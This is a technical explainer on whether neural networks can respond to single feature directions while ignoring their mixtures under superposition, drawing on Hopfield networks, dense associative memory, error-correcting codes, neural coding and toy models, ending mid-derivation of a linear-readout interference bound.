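# Can a neural network respond to single features while ignoring their mixtures when features share dimensions?

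## What it means to respond to a feature and not to a mixture

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, or as a vector (an arrow) from the origin to that point. In a language model, d is often several thousand.

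Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, mostly describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the activation carries information about, such as that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. The term has no generally accepted definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It tentatively uses the third. It objects to the first because cat and car seem to be features while cat+car seems to be a mixture of features, and that difference disappears if every function counts as a feature.

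We can instead look for the difference between a feature and a mixture in how the network behaves. For example, later layers might react strongly to the directions for cat and car, but only weakly to a direction halfway between them. Whether this is possible when the network has more features than dimensions is a mathematical question, but we need experiments to find out whether it happens.

### Directions, readings and overlap

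Most of this work assumes that each feature has a feature direction, an arrow of length 1 in activation space, written here as f₁, f₂ and so on. A feature present with strength x contributes x times its direction, and the activation is the sum of all these contributions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The classic evidence for it comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Nobody has a list of the true feature directions for a real language model.

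A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. We call this sum a reading. For two arrows of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A neuron takes the inner product of the activation with its weights and then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

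If all feature directions stand at right angles, the reading along f₁ is exactly the strength of feature 1. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at mutual right angles. With F features and F larger than d, some of them must overlap, and the reading along f₁ becomes

reading along f₁ = x₁ + x₂(f₁·f₂) + x₃(f₁·f₃) + …

where f₁·f₂ is the inner product of two feature directions. Everything after x₁ is interference: a spurious reading that other active features cause. Superposition is the name that Elhage and colleagues gave to the representation of more features than dimensions.

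The harm from interference depends on which features occur together. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. When all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero. The activation is then the same as for an input with no features, so no later computation can tell the two inputs apart.

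The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional layer can hold very many features with small overlaps. But these overlaps add up when several features are active at once. If ten features are active at strength 1 and each has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction of an absent eleventh, the reading for the absent feature is 1, the same as if it alone were active at strength 1.

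Elhage and colleagues measure how exposed a direction is to other features by summing the squares of its overlaps with their directions. Once the sum reaches 1, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. For directions of length 1, a bound from Shi and colleagues on the total overlap implies that this sum averages at least F/d − 1, where F is the number of features and d is the number of dimensions. In a layer with twice as many features as dimensions, the average is therefore at least 1.

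Such a layer can still work because features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them, k, are active on any one input. A text about French cooking, for example, would not activate the features for Haskell code, chess openings or kidney disease. The combinations that would look like an absent feature usually require many features to be active at once, in particular proportions, which rarely happens with sparse inputs. The remaining interference is mostly small, and a nonlinear step can remove small values.

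### Error-correcting codes

Engineers met a related problem in the 1940s. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) addresses large computing machines that had to perform many operations without an error in the end result. An error-correcting code uses as valid words only some of the possible strings of symbols, chosen to differ from one another in several places. In the simplest example, the sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If 010 arrives, it differs from 000 in one place and from 111 in two, so the receiver restores it to 000. Hamming's best-known code needs fewer extra bits for each bit of the message. It has 16 valid words of seven bits, any two of which differ in at least three places, so the receiver can repair any single flipped bit.

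For a network, the valid words are the clean combinations of a few feature directions, the damage is interference or other noise, and error correction is a step that brings the activation back to the nearest clean combination. Hamming's code gets its redundancy by using seven bits to carry four. Superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions, so its redundancy comes from sparsity instead. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a small network in which 50 neurons handle 100 features, with two features active on an average input. Exactly two features out of 100 can be active in 4,950 ways, while 50 neurons that are each either on or off have about 10¹⁵ patterns. The layer therefore has many more patterns than there are combinations of features that actually occur, even though it has fewer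 neurons than features.

In that network, each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, which the two researchers call its codeword. Codewords share neurons, so an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, which is a form of interference. This report uses "code" for the whole collection of directions or neuron sets, and "codeword" for the direction or set belonging to one feature. The analogy with Hamming is loose because features vary in strength instead of being only on or off, and a weak feature can look exactly like noise.

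### A sum and a mixture

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are at right angles, and each feature has a detector that fires when the reading along its direction is at least 0.8.

| Activation | Length | Reading along f₁ | Reading along f₂ | Detectors that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | the one for f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1.414 | 1 | 1 | both |
| (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | neither |

The sum f₁ + f₂ is the activation for a French text that mentions a dog. Both features are present at full strength, so both detectors should fire. The mixture (f₁ + f₂)/√2 has the same length as a single feature direction but only partly matches each of the two, so in a selective network neither detector should fire.

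The two arrows point the same way and differ only in length, so no detector can ignore the mixture's direction at every length and still respond when both features are present. If the mixture is stretched from length 1 to about 1.13, both detectors fire, as they should, since each feature is then present at strength 0.8. Selectivity is therefore a claim about arrows of equal length, or equivalently about how far an activation must go along a direction before a detector fires. It also means that the detectors ignore an activation of (f₁ + f₂)/√2 whether it is noise or comes from an input with both features present at strength 0.707.

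To ignore an even mixture of two orthogonal features, scaled to length 1, the detectors need a threshold above 0.707, which is the mixture's component along each feature direction. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and an arrow of length 1 tilts from f₁ toward f₂. The detector for f₁ fires up to an angle of about 37 degrees, the detector for f₂ fires from about 53 degrees on, and neither fires in between. Overlap between f₁ and f₂ narrows this gap. If f₁·f₂ is 0.28 instead of 0, an even mixture of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along both directions, and both detectors fire. A third feature f₃ can also cause a false detection. If f₃ has an overlap of 0.4 with each of two orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂, the sum f₁ + f₂ has a component of 0.8 along f₃, so the detector for f₃ fires even though that feature is absent. Whether the detectors work therefore depends on the choice of directions as well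 as the threshold.

The result also depends on how later layers combine the readings. If the response adds the readings, a pure direction scores 1 and the mixture scores 1.414. If it adds their squares, both score 1. If it adds their fourth powers, the pure direction still scores 1, but the mixture scores only 0.5. This power is the exponent p in the response model of the June 2026 experiments. Researchers look for values of p above 2 because the scores tie at p = 2.

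### Global, local and normalised selectivity

The experiments in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) pushed ordinary activations inside language models in a chosen direction and measured the change in a much later layer. Small pushes had almost no effect, and researchers call this range an activation plateau. A direction counts as sensitive if a short push along it leaves the plateau. "The network favours feature directions" can therefore mean at least three things.

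In the **global** sense, every feature direction draws more response than any non-feature direction, for pushes of the same length. This can hold only if all features are equally sensitive. The response of an ordinary network changes continuously with direction, so a non-feature direction very close to a highly sensitive feature draws nearly the same response as that feature. If another feature is clearly less sensitive, the non-feature direction draws more response than that feature, and the global sense fails. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity differed by up to a factor of about 70 between directions, when they measured response by the change in the model's predicted probabilities. That figure does not separate features from other directions, but it gives some reason to doubt that all features are equally sensitive.

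In the **local** sense, each feature direction only has to be a peak among its neighbours, meaning that tilting the push slightly in any direction lowers the response. The peaks may have different heights, so a weak feature can be a peak even though a mixture of two strong features produces a much larger response.

The **normalised** sense compares a mixture with its ingredients after rescaling each ingredient by the network's sensitivity to it. Suppose a push of length 1 along f₁ is enough to leave the plateau, while f₂ needs a push of length 4. We count each of these pushes as one unit. If the network responds no more readily to pure directions than to mixtures, an even mixture leaves the plateau at a length of 1 in these units, or about 0.71 units of each ingredient. If it instead takes 0.9 units of each, the rescaled length is 1.27, which is 27 percent longer than either ingredient needs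 alone, so the response is selective in the normalised sense. In the original units, however, that push has a length of only 3.7, less than the 4 that f₂ needs alone, so the same network fails the global test.

The literature sometimes shifts from one sense to another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the normalised sense, since they rescaled each direction by the size of the push at which it leaves the plateau, but part of their theoretical argument concerns the global sense. They also tilted candidate feature directions step by step toward random ones, and the exponent p fell from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This result is related to the local sense but doesn't test it, because p describes how a pair of directions combines, not how high the response is at a single direction. Results can be clearer when the true features are known. For a small artificial denoising network, the online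 version of *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* shows two feature directions leaving the plateau first, their even mixture later, and random directions last.

### Candidates for the units of computation

The main activation vector of a language model is the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. The model's architecture does not make any direction in this vector special. Elhage and colleagues argue this for representations of this type with a thought experiment. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the weights that follow, the network computes exactly what it did before. If later layers nevertheless respond more to certain directions than to their mixtures, they learned that preference in training. Those directions are then of interest for interpretability, because they are candidates for the units in which the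 network computes.

Such a test would be useful because the usual evidence for a feature is indirect. The most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often judge these directions by how well a verbal description fits them. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. They cite work in which autoencoders whose directions barely changed from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Measuring the network's own sensitivity does not require anyone to find the direction meaningful or to label examples of the feature.

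Ferreira da Silva also tried the measurement on directions from J-lens, an Anthropic technique that assigns a direction to each token (a word or piece of a word), in the model Qwen3.6-27B. The directions did not come out as privileged. This made him trust J-lens less, but because J-lens seemed sound on other grounds, he also trusted his own measurement less. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively think that selectivity is necessary for a feature but not enough to identify one.

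## Associative memories and neural codes before 2022

Physicists analysed the conflict between pure patterns and their mixtures in the 1980s, before interpretability research began. In their models of memory, a network that stores several patterns can also settle into blends of them.

### The Hopfield network as a decoder

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. It has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1. A pattern is one assignment of these values, for example a black-and-white picture with one neuron per pixel. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, give the strength of the connection between neurons i and j as

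Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all stored patterns)

where ξᵢ is a pattern's value at neuron i. Two neurons that have the same value in most patterns therefore get a positive connection.

The overlap m between the network's state and a pattern is the average, over all neurons, of the state's value times the pattern's value. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if half the neurons match and −1 if every neuron has the opposite value. It is also the cosine of the angle between the two, so it corresponds to a reading along a feature direction. Apart from a constant, the energy per neuron is

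E = −½ (m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …)

with one term for each stored pattern. The network updates one neuron at a time and gives it whichever value makes the energy lower. The energy never rises, so the network must eventually stop at a local minimum, a state in which no single flip lowers the energy further. If the stored patterns are local minima, an input that resembles one of them usually ends there. This is error correction in Hamming's sense, with the patterns as codewords. It needs no separate decoding device, and *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate* (2014) accordingly describes Hopfield networks as their own decoders.

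Each neuron takes the sign of its input, which is approximately

input to neuron i = m₁ξᵢ¹ + m₂ξᵢ² + m₃ξᵢ³ + …

Every pattern contributes its own value at that neuron, weighted by its overlap with the current state. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores 50 random patterns and starts from a copy of pattern 1 with 10 percent of the neurons wrong. Pattern 1 has an overlap of 0.8. The other 49 have small random overlaps, typically about 0.03, and their contributions add up to interference of about 0.22, which rarely outweighs 0.8. The first update therefore leaves fewer than one neuron in 5,000 wrong.

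Interference grows with the number of stored patterns. Amit and colleagues calculated that retrieval in a network of N neurons breaks down at about 0.138N patterns, and that just below this limit the network returns a state with about 1.5 percent of its neurons wrong. Perfect retrieval requires the number of patterns to stay below about N/(2 ln N), which is 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. The original Hopfield network therefore stores fewer patterns than it has neurons, whereas a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions.

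### Mixtures as false memories

A majority vote of three random patterns sets each neuron to the value that at least two of them have there. This mixture differs from pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 both disagree with it, which happens at a quarter of the neurons, so its overlap with pattern 1 is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The same holds for patterns 2 and 3. Comparing a pure pattern with a mixture is fair because every entry is +1 or −1, which gives all states of the network the same length.

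In the majority-vote state, each neuron's input is half the sum of the three patterns' values at that neuron. The sign of that sum is the majority value, which the neuron already has, so no neuron flips. The state is therefore stable, even though nobody stored it as a memory.

However, the mixture is less robust than a real memory. Every neuron has an input of size 1 in a pure pattern, but three quarters of the neurons in the majority vote have an input of only 1/2, because one pattern has the opposite sign from the other two, so a smaller disturbance can flip them. Amit and colleagues described random errors in the updates by a temperature T, scaled so that pure patterns become stable below T = 1 if the network stores only a few. They found that mixtures become stable only below T = 0.46. Interference from other stored patterns has a similar effect. Even without random errors, mixtures of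 three patterns are stable only if the network stores fewer than about 0.03N patterns, and at 0.02N the temperature must also be below 0.14. Mixtures of more patterns tolerate even less noise. A moderate amount of noise can therefore help by making the mixtures unstable while the memories remain stable.

Mixtures never have the lowest energy. The majority vote of three patterns has an energy of −0.375 per neuron, compared with −0.5 for a pure pattern. But mixtures can far outnumber pure states. A network that stores 20 patterns has 40 pure states, because the inverse of each pattern has the same energy as the pattern, and 9,120 possible majority votes of three patterns or their inverses.

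A mixture of two patterns, by contrast, is unstable. The two patterns disagree at half of the neurons, where their contributions cancel if the network overlaps equally with both. If one overlap is slightly larger, that pattern determines all of these neurons, and the network moves to it. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) links the instability of mixtures of even numbers of patterns to this cancellation, but finds that mixtures of even and odd numbers can both be stable in a diluted version of the model. The stability of mixtures also depends on the neurons having only two possible values. In the simulations of *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025), where each neuron is a vector with 16 components, a network started at a mixture of three patterns first stays near it but always ends at one of the three.

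A memory that has to return a single item should choose one pattern, but a language model reading the French text about a dog should keep both features. The superimposed codes used in group testing, where laboratories test pooled samples, are the closer precedent for reading several items at once.

### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity of the original network to its energy. Squaring the overlaps makes the energy fall too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so several memories contribute amounts of similar size. They replaced the square by a general function F (not to be confused with F as the number of features):

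E = −[F(overlap with pattern 1) + F(overlap with pattern 2) + …], with F(x) = xⁿ

Here the overlap is the sum over all neurons instead of the average, which only changes the scale. At n = 2 this is the original network. A higher power widens the gap between one large overlap and several moderate ones.

For example, the majority vote of three patterns has an average overlap of 1/2 with each pattern, so its summed score is 3/2ⁿ, compared with 1 for a pure pattern. The table also includes the even mixture of three orthogonal directions, scaled to length 1 but not rounded to +1 and −1.

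| Power n | Pure pattern | Even mixture of length 1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

At n = 2 the even mixture scores the same as the pure pattern, as it does when a network adds the squares of its readings. The majority vote scores only 0.75 because rounding each neuron to +1 or −1 moves the state partly out of the space that the three patterns span. Only a power above 2 gives pure patterns an advantage that doesn't depend on this rounding.

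The same sharpening raises the capacity. If one neuron of a stored pattern flips, that pattern's contribution to the energy changes by about 2nNⁿ⁻¹. With P patterns stored, the others change the energy by random amounts that typically add up to 2n√(c·P·Nⁿ⁻¹), where c is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. The pattern is stable as long as the first change is clearly larger than the second, so P can grow in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹. Krotov and Hopfield obtained a limit of Nⁿ⁻¹/(2c ln N) patterns for perfect recovery. With 100 neurons, this gives about 11 patterns at n = 2, 360 at n = 3 and 7,200 at n = 4. In *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) proved the corresponding result for a closely related polynomial model.

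Krotov and Hopfield also give an example small enough to check by hand. The logical function XOR outputs +1 if its two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal. They stored the four correct combinations of two inputs and an output in only three neurons:

(−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1)

The state (1, 1, 1) is a wrong answer and also the majority vote of the last three patterns. The correct state (1, 1, −1) has an overlap of 3 with itself and −1 with each of the other patterns, so its squared overlaps add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The wrong state has overlaps of −3, 1, 1 and 1, whose squares also add up to 12. With cubes, the correct state scores 24 and the wrong one −24, so the network can choose correctly. A fourth power would produce another tie, because the wrong state is the inverse of a stored pattern and even powers remove the sign. If negative overlaps are set to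 zero before the power is applied, the network also works with squares (n = 2), where the correct state scores 9 and the wrong one 3.

### What a higher power leaves unsolved

A mixture can be stable despite a lower score. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) proves that, in large networks, majority votes of any fixed odd number of patterns remain local minima with quadratic, polynomial and exponential energies, if the number of stored patterns stays below a limit that depends on the energy. With power n, each pattern contributes to a neuron's input with weight mⁿ⁻¹, where m is the pattern's overlap with the network's state. A majority vote of three patterns overlaps equally with all three, so their weights are equal for any power and each neuron's state still matches the sign of its input.

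A higher power makes the mixture easier to leave. If one overlap is slightly larger than the others, raising them all to a higher power increases its lead. If we start from the majority vote in a network that stores few other patterns and change some neurons to match pattern 1, the weights imply that pattern 1 takes over once we have changed more than 8.3 percent of all neurons at n = 2, 4.3 percent at n = 3 or 2.9 percent at n = 4. The mixture is still stable, but fewer inputs end there.

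The regions from which the network reaches the real memories can shrink too. In *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, Sumedha and Singh (2026) derived an equation for how close an input must be to its pattern in a heavily loaded network. If the combined interference from the other patterns has a variance of 0.1, their equation implies that the input must match on about 71 percent of the neurons at n = 3, 84 percent at n = 4 and 90 percent at n = 5. An input that gets this close ends nearer to the exact pattern when the power is higher, but higher powers also weaken faint cues, which is a problem for features that vary in strength.

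Demircigil and colleagues replaced the polynomial with F(x) = eˣ. They proved that the number of patterns can then grow exponentially with N while the network still corrects errors in a fixed fraction of its neurons, updating each neuron only once. With 10 percent random errors, their bound allows about e^(0.18N) patterns. That would be roughly 100 million patterns for 100 neurons, although the proof concerns the limit of large N.

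These capacities count only the N neurons that hold the pattern. A network of ordinary pairwise connections needs additional hidden neurons to compute such an energy, and according to *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026), earlier designs of this kind could store at most a number of patterns proportional to their number of hidden neurons. Storing a hundred million patterns would then take on the order of a hundred million hidden neurons. Such a network can detect its patterns selectively because it has plenty of neurons, so it doesn't explain how 50 neurons could detect 100 features. The 2026 paper proposes a design that avoids the proportional limit with a different activation function.

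Krotov and Hopfield also found that the power changes what a trained network learns. An energy with power n corresponds to a network with one hidden layer whose neurons raise positive inputs to the power n − 1 and output zero otherwise, so the ordinary ReLU corresponds to n = 2. When they trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits, all those with n = 3 had error rates below 1.6 percent, slightly better than those with n = 2. At low powers, information about a digit can be spread over several learned memories, which act as features. At very high powers, a single memory dominates the response, so it has to represent the whole digit. Intermediate powers worked best, so more selectivity did not always help, even in this simple task.

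### A code that simple dynamics can decode

Dense associative memory changes the energy function and takes random patterns as given, but a designer can also choose the patterns. Chaudhuri and Fiete (2017), in *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states*, first show why a good error-correcting code is not sufficient. They build a network whose energy minima are the 16 words of Hamming's seven-bit code. Each of the code's three parity checks requires an even number of ones in a particular group of four bits, and the energy rises with the number of failed checks.

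Failed checks show that there is an error, but not which neuron caused it. Suppose a bit that belongs to two checks flips, so that both fail. Flipping it back repairs both and lowers the energy. But each check also contains a bit that belongs to no other check, and flipping that bit lowers the energy too, because it repairs one failure. If the network repairs both failures this way, it stops at a valid word that differs from the original in three bits, although an ideal decoder would have found the right word. Chaudhuri and Fiete report that from a state with one wrong bit, more than half of the possible flips lower the energy or leave it unchanged, and all but one of these lead away from the right word.

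The solution is to connect the neurons and the checks by a sparse expander graph, in which any small group of neurons connects to many different checks, with little sharing between the neurons. If a few neurons are wrong, most of the checks connected to each wrong neuron fail, while most of those connected to a correct neuron still hold. The network can then use a local rule that flips a neuron if more of its checks fail than hold. In the simulations, each neuron belonged to between five and ten checks, and each check covered between two and six neurons. A network of 500 neurons with 4 percent of its nodes wrong returned to the nearest stable state.

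Chaudhuri and Fiete prove that the number of stable states grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that the network can correct errors in a small but fixed fraction of its neurons. Random connections usually produce a suitable graph, so the design doesn't require precise wiring. However, the network can store only patterns that satisfy the checks. This restriction matters less for a network that learns its own feature directions, since training could in principle find an arrangement that its later layers can decode.

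### Redundancy that preserves distances

Neuroscientists have asked whether the redundancy in the brain's codes serves error correction. In *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012) studied receptive-field codes, in which each neuron responds to a certain range of stimuli. The standard example is place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Their fields overlap, so each position activates a set of neurons, which is the codeword for that position.

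They simulated idealised codes of this kind for one- and two-dimensional stimuli and compared them with random codes that had the same number of neurons and codewords and about the same proportion of active neurons. Noise could silence an active neuron or activate a silent one. Although both types of code were equally redundant, the receptive-field codes were much worse at correcting errors.

The structure of the code explains this. When an animal walks out of one cell's field, only that cell's activity changes, so the codewords for two neighbouring positions can differ in a single neuron. One error can then turn a valid codeword into another valid codeword, which no decoder can detect. But the resulting mistake is small, because the wrong codeword stands for a nearby position. When Curto and colleagues counted small mistakes about the stimulus as correct, the receptive-field codes performed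 about as well as the random ones. The random codes did not reflect distances between stimuli, so a decoding error could produce a stimulus far from the true one. Curto and colleagues suggest that a code may have to correct errors less well in order to also represent how stimuli are related.

For continuous quantities such as position, a blend of two neighbouring codewords can be a reasonable answer, since the animal may be between the two places. A network that forced every blend to the nearest codeword would lose precision. Suppressing mixtures makes more sense for features that are either present or absent and whose mixtures don't represent intermediate values.

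### Neurons tuned to combinations

Some neurons respond to a combination of properties in a way that their responses to each property alone do not predict. For instance, a neuron may respond to red squares but not to red circles or green squares. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) note that researchers have observed it in sensory, decision-making and motor areas. They argue that it can help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably.

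Suppose an object is red or green, and round or square. A pure code uses four neurons, one for each property, and every object activates two of them at strength 1. A red circle and a red square both activate the neuron for red, so the distance between their activations is only √2, or about 1.41. A combination code also uses four neurons, but one for each kind of object. Only one neuron is active at a time, so it can have a strength of √2 for the same total power, measured as the sum of the squared activities. Any two different kinds of object are then 2 apart, so it takes more noise to confuse a red circle with a red square.

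The combination code does not preserve the similarity between objects. A red circle is as far from a green square as from a red square, so an error is as likely to change both properties as one. The number of neurons it needs also grows quickly. For three properties with ten possible values each, it needs 1,000 neurons, one per combination, while a pure code needs 30.

Neurons tuned to combinations of features can also add dimensions to a population's activity, which lets a later layer separate more groups of stimuli with a simple weighted sum. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task, in which neurons tuned to nonlinear mixtures gave the population's activity more dimensions than neurons tuned to single conditions or linear mixtures would have. In the example with four objects, no weighted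 sum of the pure neurons can separate red circles and green squares from the other two kinds, which is the XOR problem again. With one neuron per object, adding the activities of the red-circle and green-square neurons separates them.

A network that ignores mixtures can still support combination neurons. Suppose the directions for red and square are orthogonal, and a combination neuron adds the readings along them and fires above 1.5. Either feature alone gives 1, the even mixture of length 1 gives 1.41, and both features at full strength give 2, so the neuron fires only in the last case. Suppressing the mixture does harm if weakly red, weakly square objects are common and matter to the task. A network might also give red squares their own direction, close to the even mixture of red and square. A strong response to that mixture would then be evidence of another feature, not of poor selectivity.

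## Toy models and the limits of linear readout, 2022 to 2026

In a Hopfield network, a fixed rule sets the connection weights from chosen patterns. Elhage and colleagues instead let training determine the feature directions, in networks small enough that they could inspect every weight.

### Five features in two dimensions

The input to their toy model is a list of F numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list, x, to d numbers and then tries to restore it:

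h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. To compute output i, the model therefore takes the reading along feature i's direction, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between input and output, weighted by each feature's importance. The experimenters know every true direction because they create the features.

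How the network stores five features of unequal importance in two dimensions depends on sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature is zero. If all features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stores all five as a pentagon. The same kind of network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions.

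A pair of features represented in opposite directions shows why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension, each present independently with probability p. Feature 1 contributes +1 and feature 2 contributes −1. If only one is present, the sign identifies it, and a ReLU on each output sets the absent feature's negative reading to zero. If both are present, they cancel and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

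Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, these networks used about half a dimension per stored feature, because most features were stored in pairs with opposite directions. At other sparsities, the feature directions formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers also measured each feature's share of a dimension. When all directions have length 1, this share is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between the feature's direction and every feature's direction, including its own.

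| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Readings of the others when one feature is active | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own axis | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 0.31 and 0 |

A larger layer can hold many such groups at right angles to one another, so features interfere only within their group. Thirty dimensions have room for 30 opposite pairs, and two features drawn at random from these 60 have a 1 in 59 chance of belonging to the same pair. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model, but they are more confident that superposition also occurs in real networks.

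### What the filter does to mixtures

The pentagon is the only arrangement in the table that leaves some interference after the ReLU. When one feature is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours gets a reading of 0.31. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature, so the directions have to be longer. To remove all the interference and still return 1 for a feature of strength 1, the squared length of each direction must be 1.45 and the bias −0.45. A feature of strength 0.5 then reads as only 0.28, and a feature weaker than 0.31 reads as 0. The trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias, which kept more of the weak features but left some interference.

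The bias also determines how the network treats mixtures. A ReLU without a bias leaves the two readings of 0.707 from an even mixture of orthogonal features unchanged, so their squares still add up to 1, the same as for a pure feature. With the pentagon's bias of −0.45, the two outputs for features from different groups fall to 0.58, and their squares add up to only 0.66, while the pure feature still gives 1. A threshold that removes interference therefore also makes the network somewhat selective for pure features, but it suppresses weak features.

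Within a group, the filter can fail even for features at full strength. In the triangle, f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, which has length 1, so two features at full strength produce the same vector as their even mixture of length 1. Both features get a reading of 0.5, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 misses both. The pentagon can produce a false detection, because two features that are not neighbours add up to 0.62 times the feature between them. The two present features then get readings of 0.19, while the absent one gets 0.62.

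An adversary can exploit such overlaps. Elhage and colleagues added small amounts of many features to an input. They chose the amounts so that the interference accumulated on one output, and limited the total change to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The network filters out interference that is common in its training data, but not every combination of partial matches.

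### Storage and one step of computation

Most of these experiments test storage, in which the network puts features into a small space and reads them out once. Elhage and colleagues tested computation with a single task, in which a network had to return the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a feature with its own neurons needs two of them, and 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When features were often active, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons served several, until all of them did.

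In one of these trained networks, a neuron receives feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −1/2, and sends its activity to outputs 1 and 2 with weights 1/2 and 2. If feature 1 has the value 1, the neuron's activity is 2. It contributes the correct value of 1 to output 1, but also adds 4 to output 2, where it should add nothing. If feature 2 has the value −1, the neuron contributes 1 to output 2 and only 0.25 to output 1. The network therefore concentrates the interference on output 2. A second neuron pushes output 2 far below zero whenever feature 1 would interfere with it, and the final ReLU removes the negative value.

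This shows that a network can compute with shared neurons, but the task ends after one hidden layer, and each feature has its own output. The results never have to return to a shared space, so no later layer has to work with the remaining errors. Elhage and colleagues left open which computations are possible on features in superposition and whether the absolute value is typical of them.

### Why no linear readout is clean

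The ReLU is necessary because weighted sums alone can't remove interference. A linear readout computes F readings from the d numbers of an activation. Let Mᵢⱼ be the reading for feature i when only feature j is active, at strength 1. A clean readout would have Mᵢᵢ = 1 and all other entries equal to 0.

We have to fix Mᵢᵢ at 1, because otherwise shrinking all the readings would make interference look small. If we multiply all readings in the triangle by 2/3, the total squared error falls from 1.5 to 1, but the interference is still half as large as the signal.

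Once every feature's own reading is 1, the mean squared interference obeys a lower bound, the rank-trace floor:

mean of Mᵢⱼ² over all pairs i ≠ j ≥ (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof based on a standard argument. All readings pass through only d numbers, so M has rank at most d. It therefore has at most d nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along different directions. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is F, and a trace is never larger than the sum of the singular values. For any d numbers, the square of their sum is at most d times the sum of their squares. Finally, the squares of the singular values add up to the same total as the squares of all entries of M. Together these facts give

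F² ≤ d × (sum of all Mᵢⱼ²)

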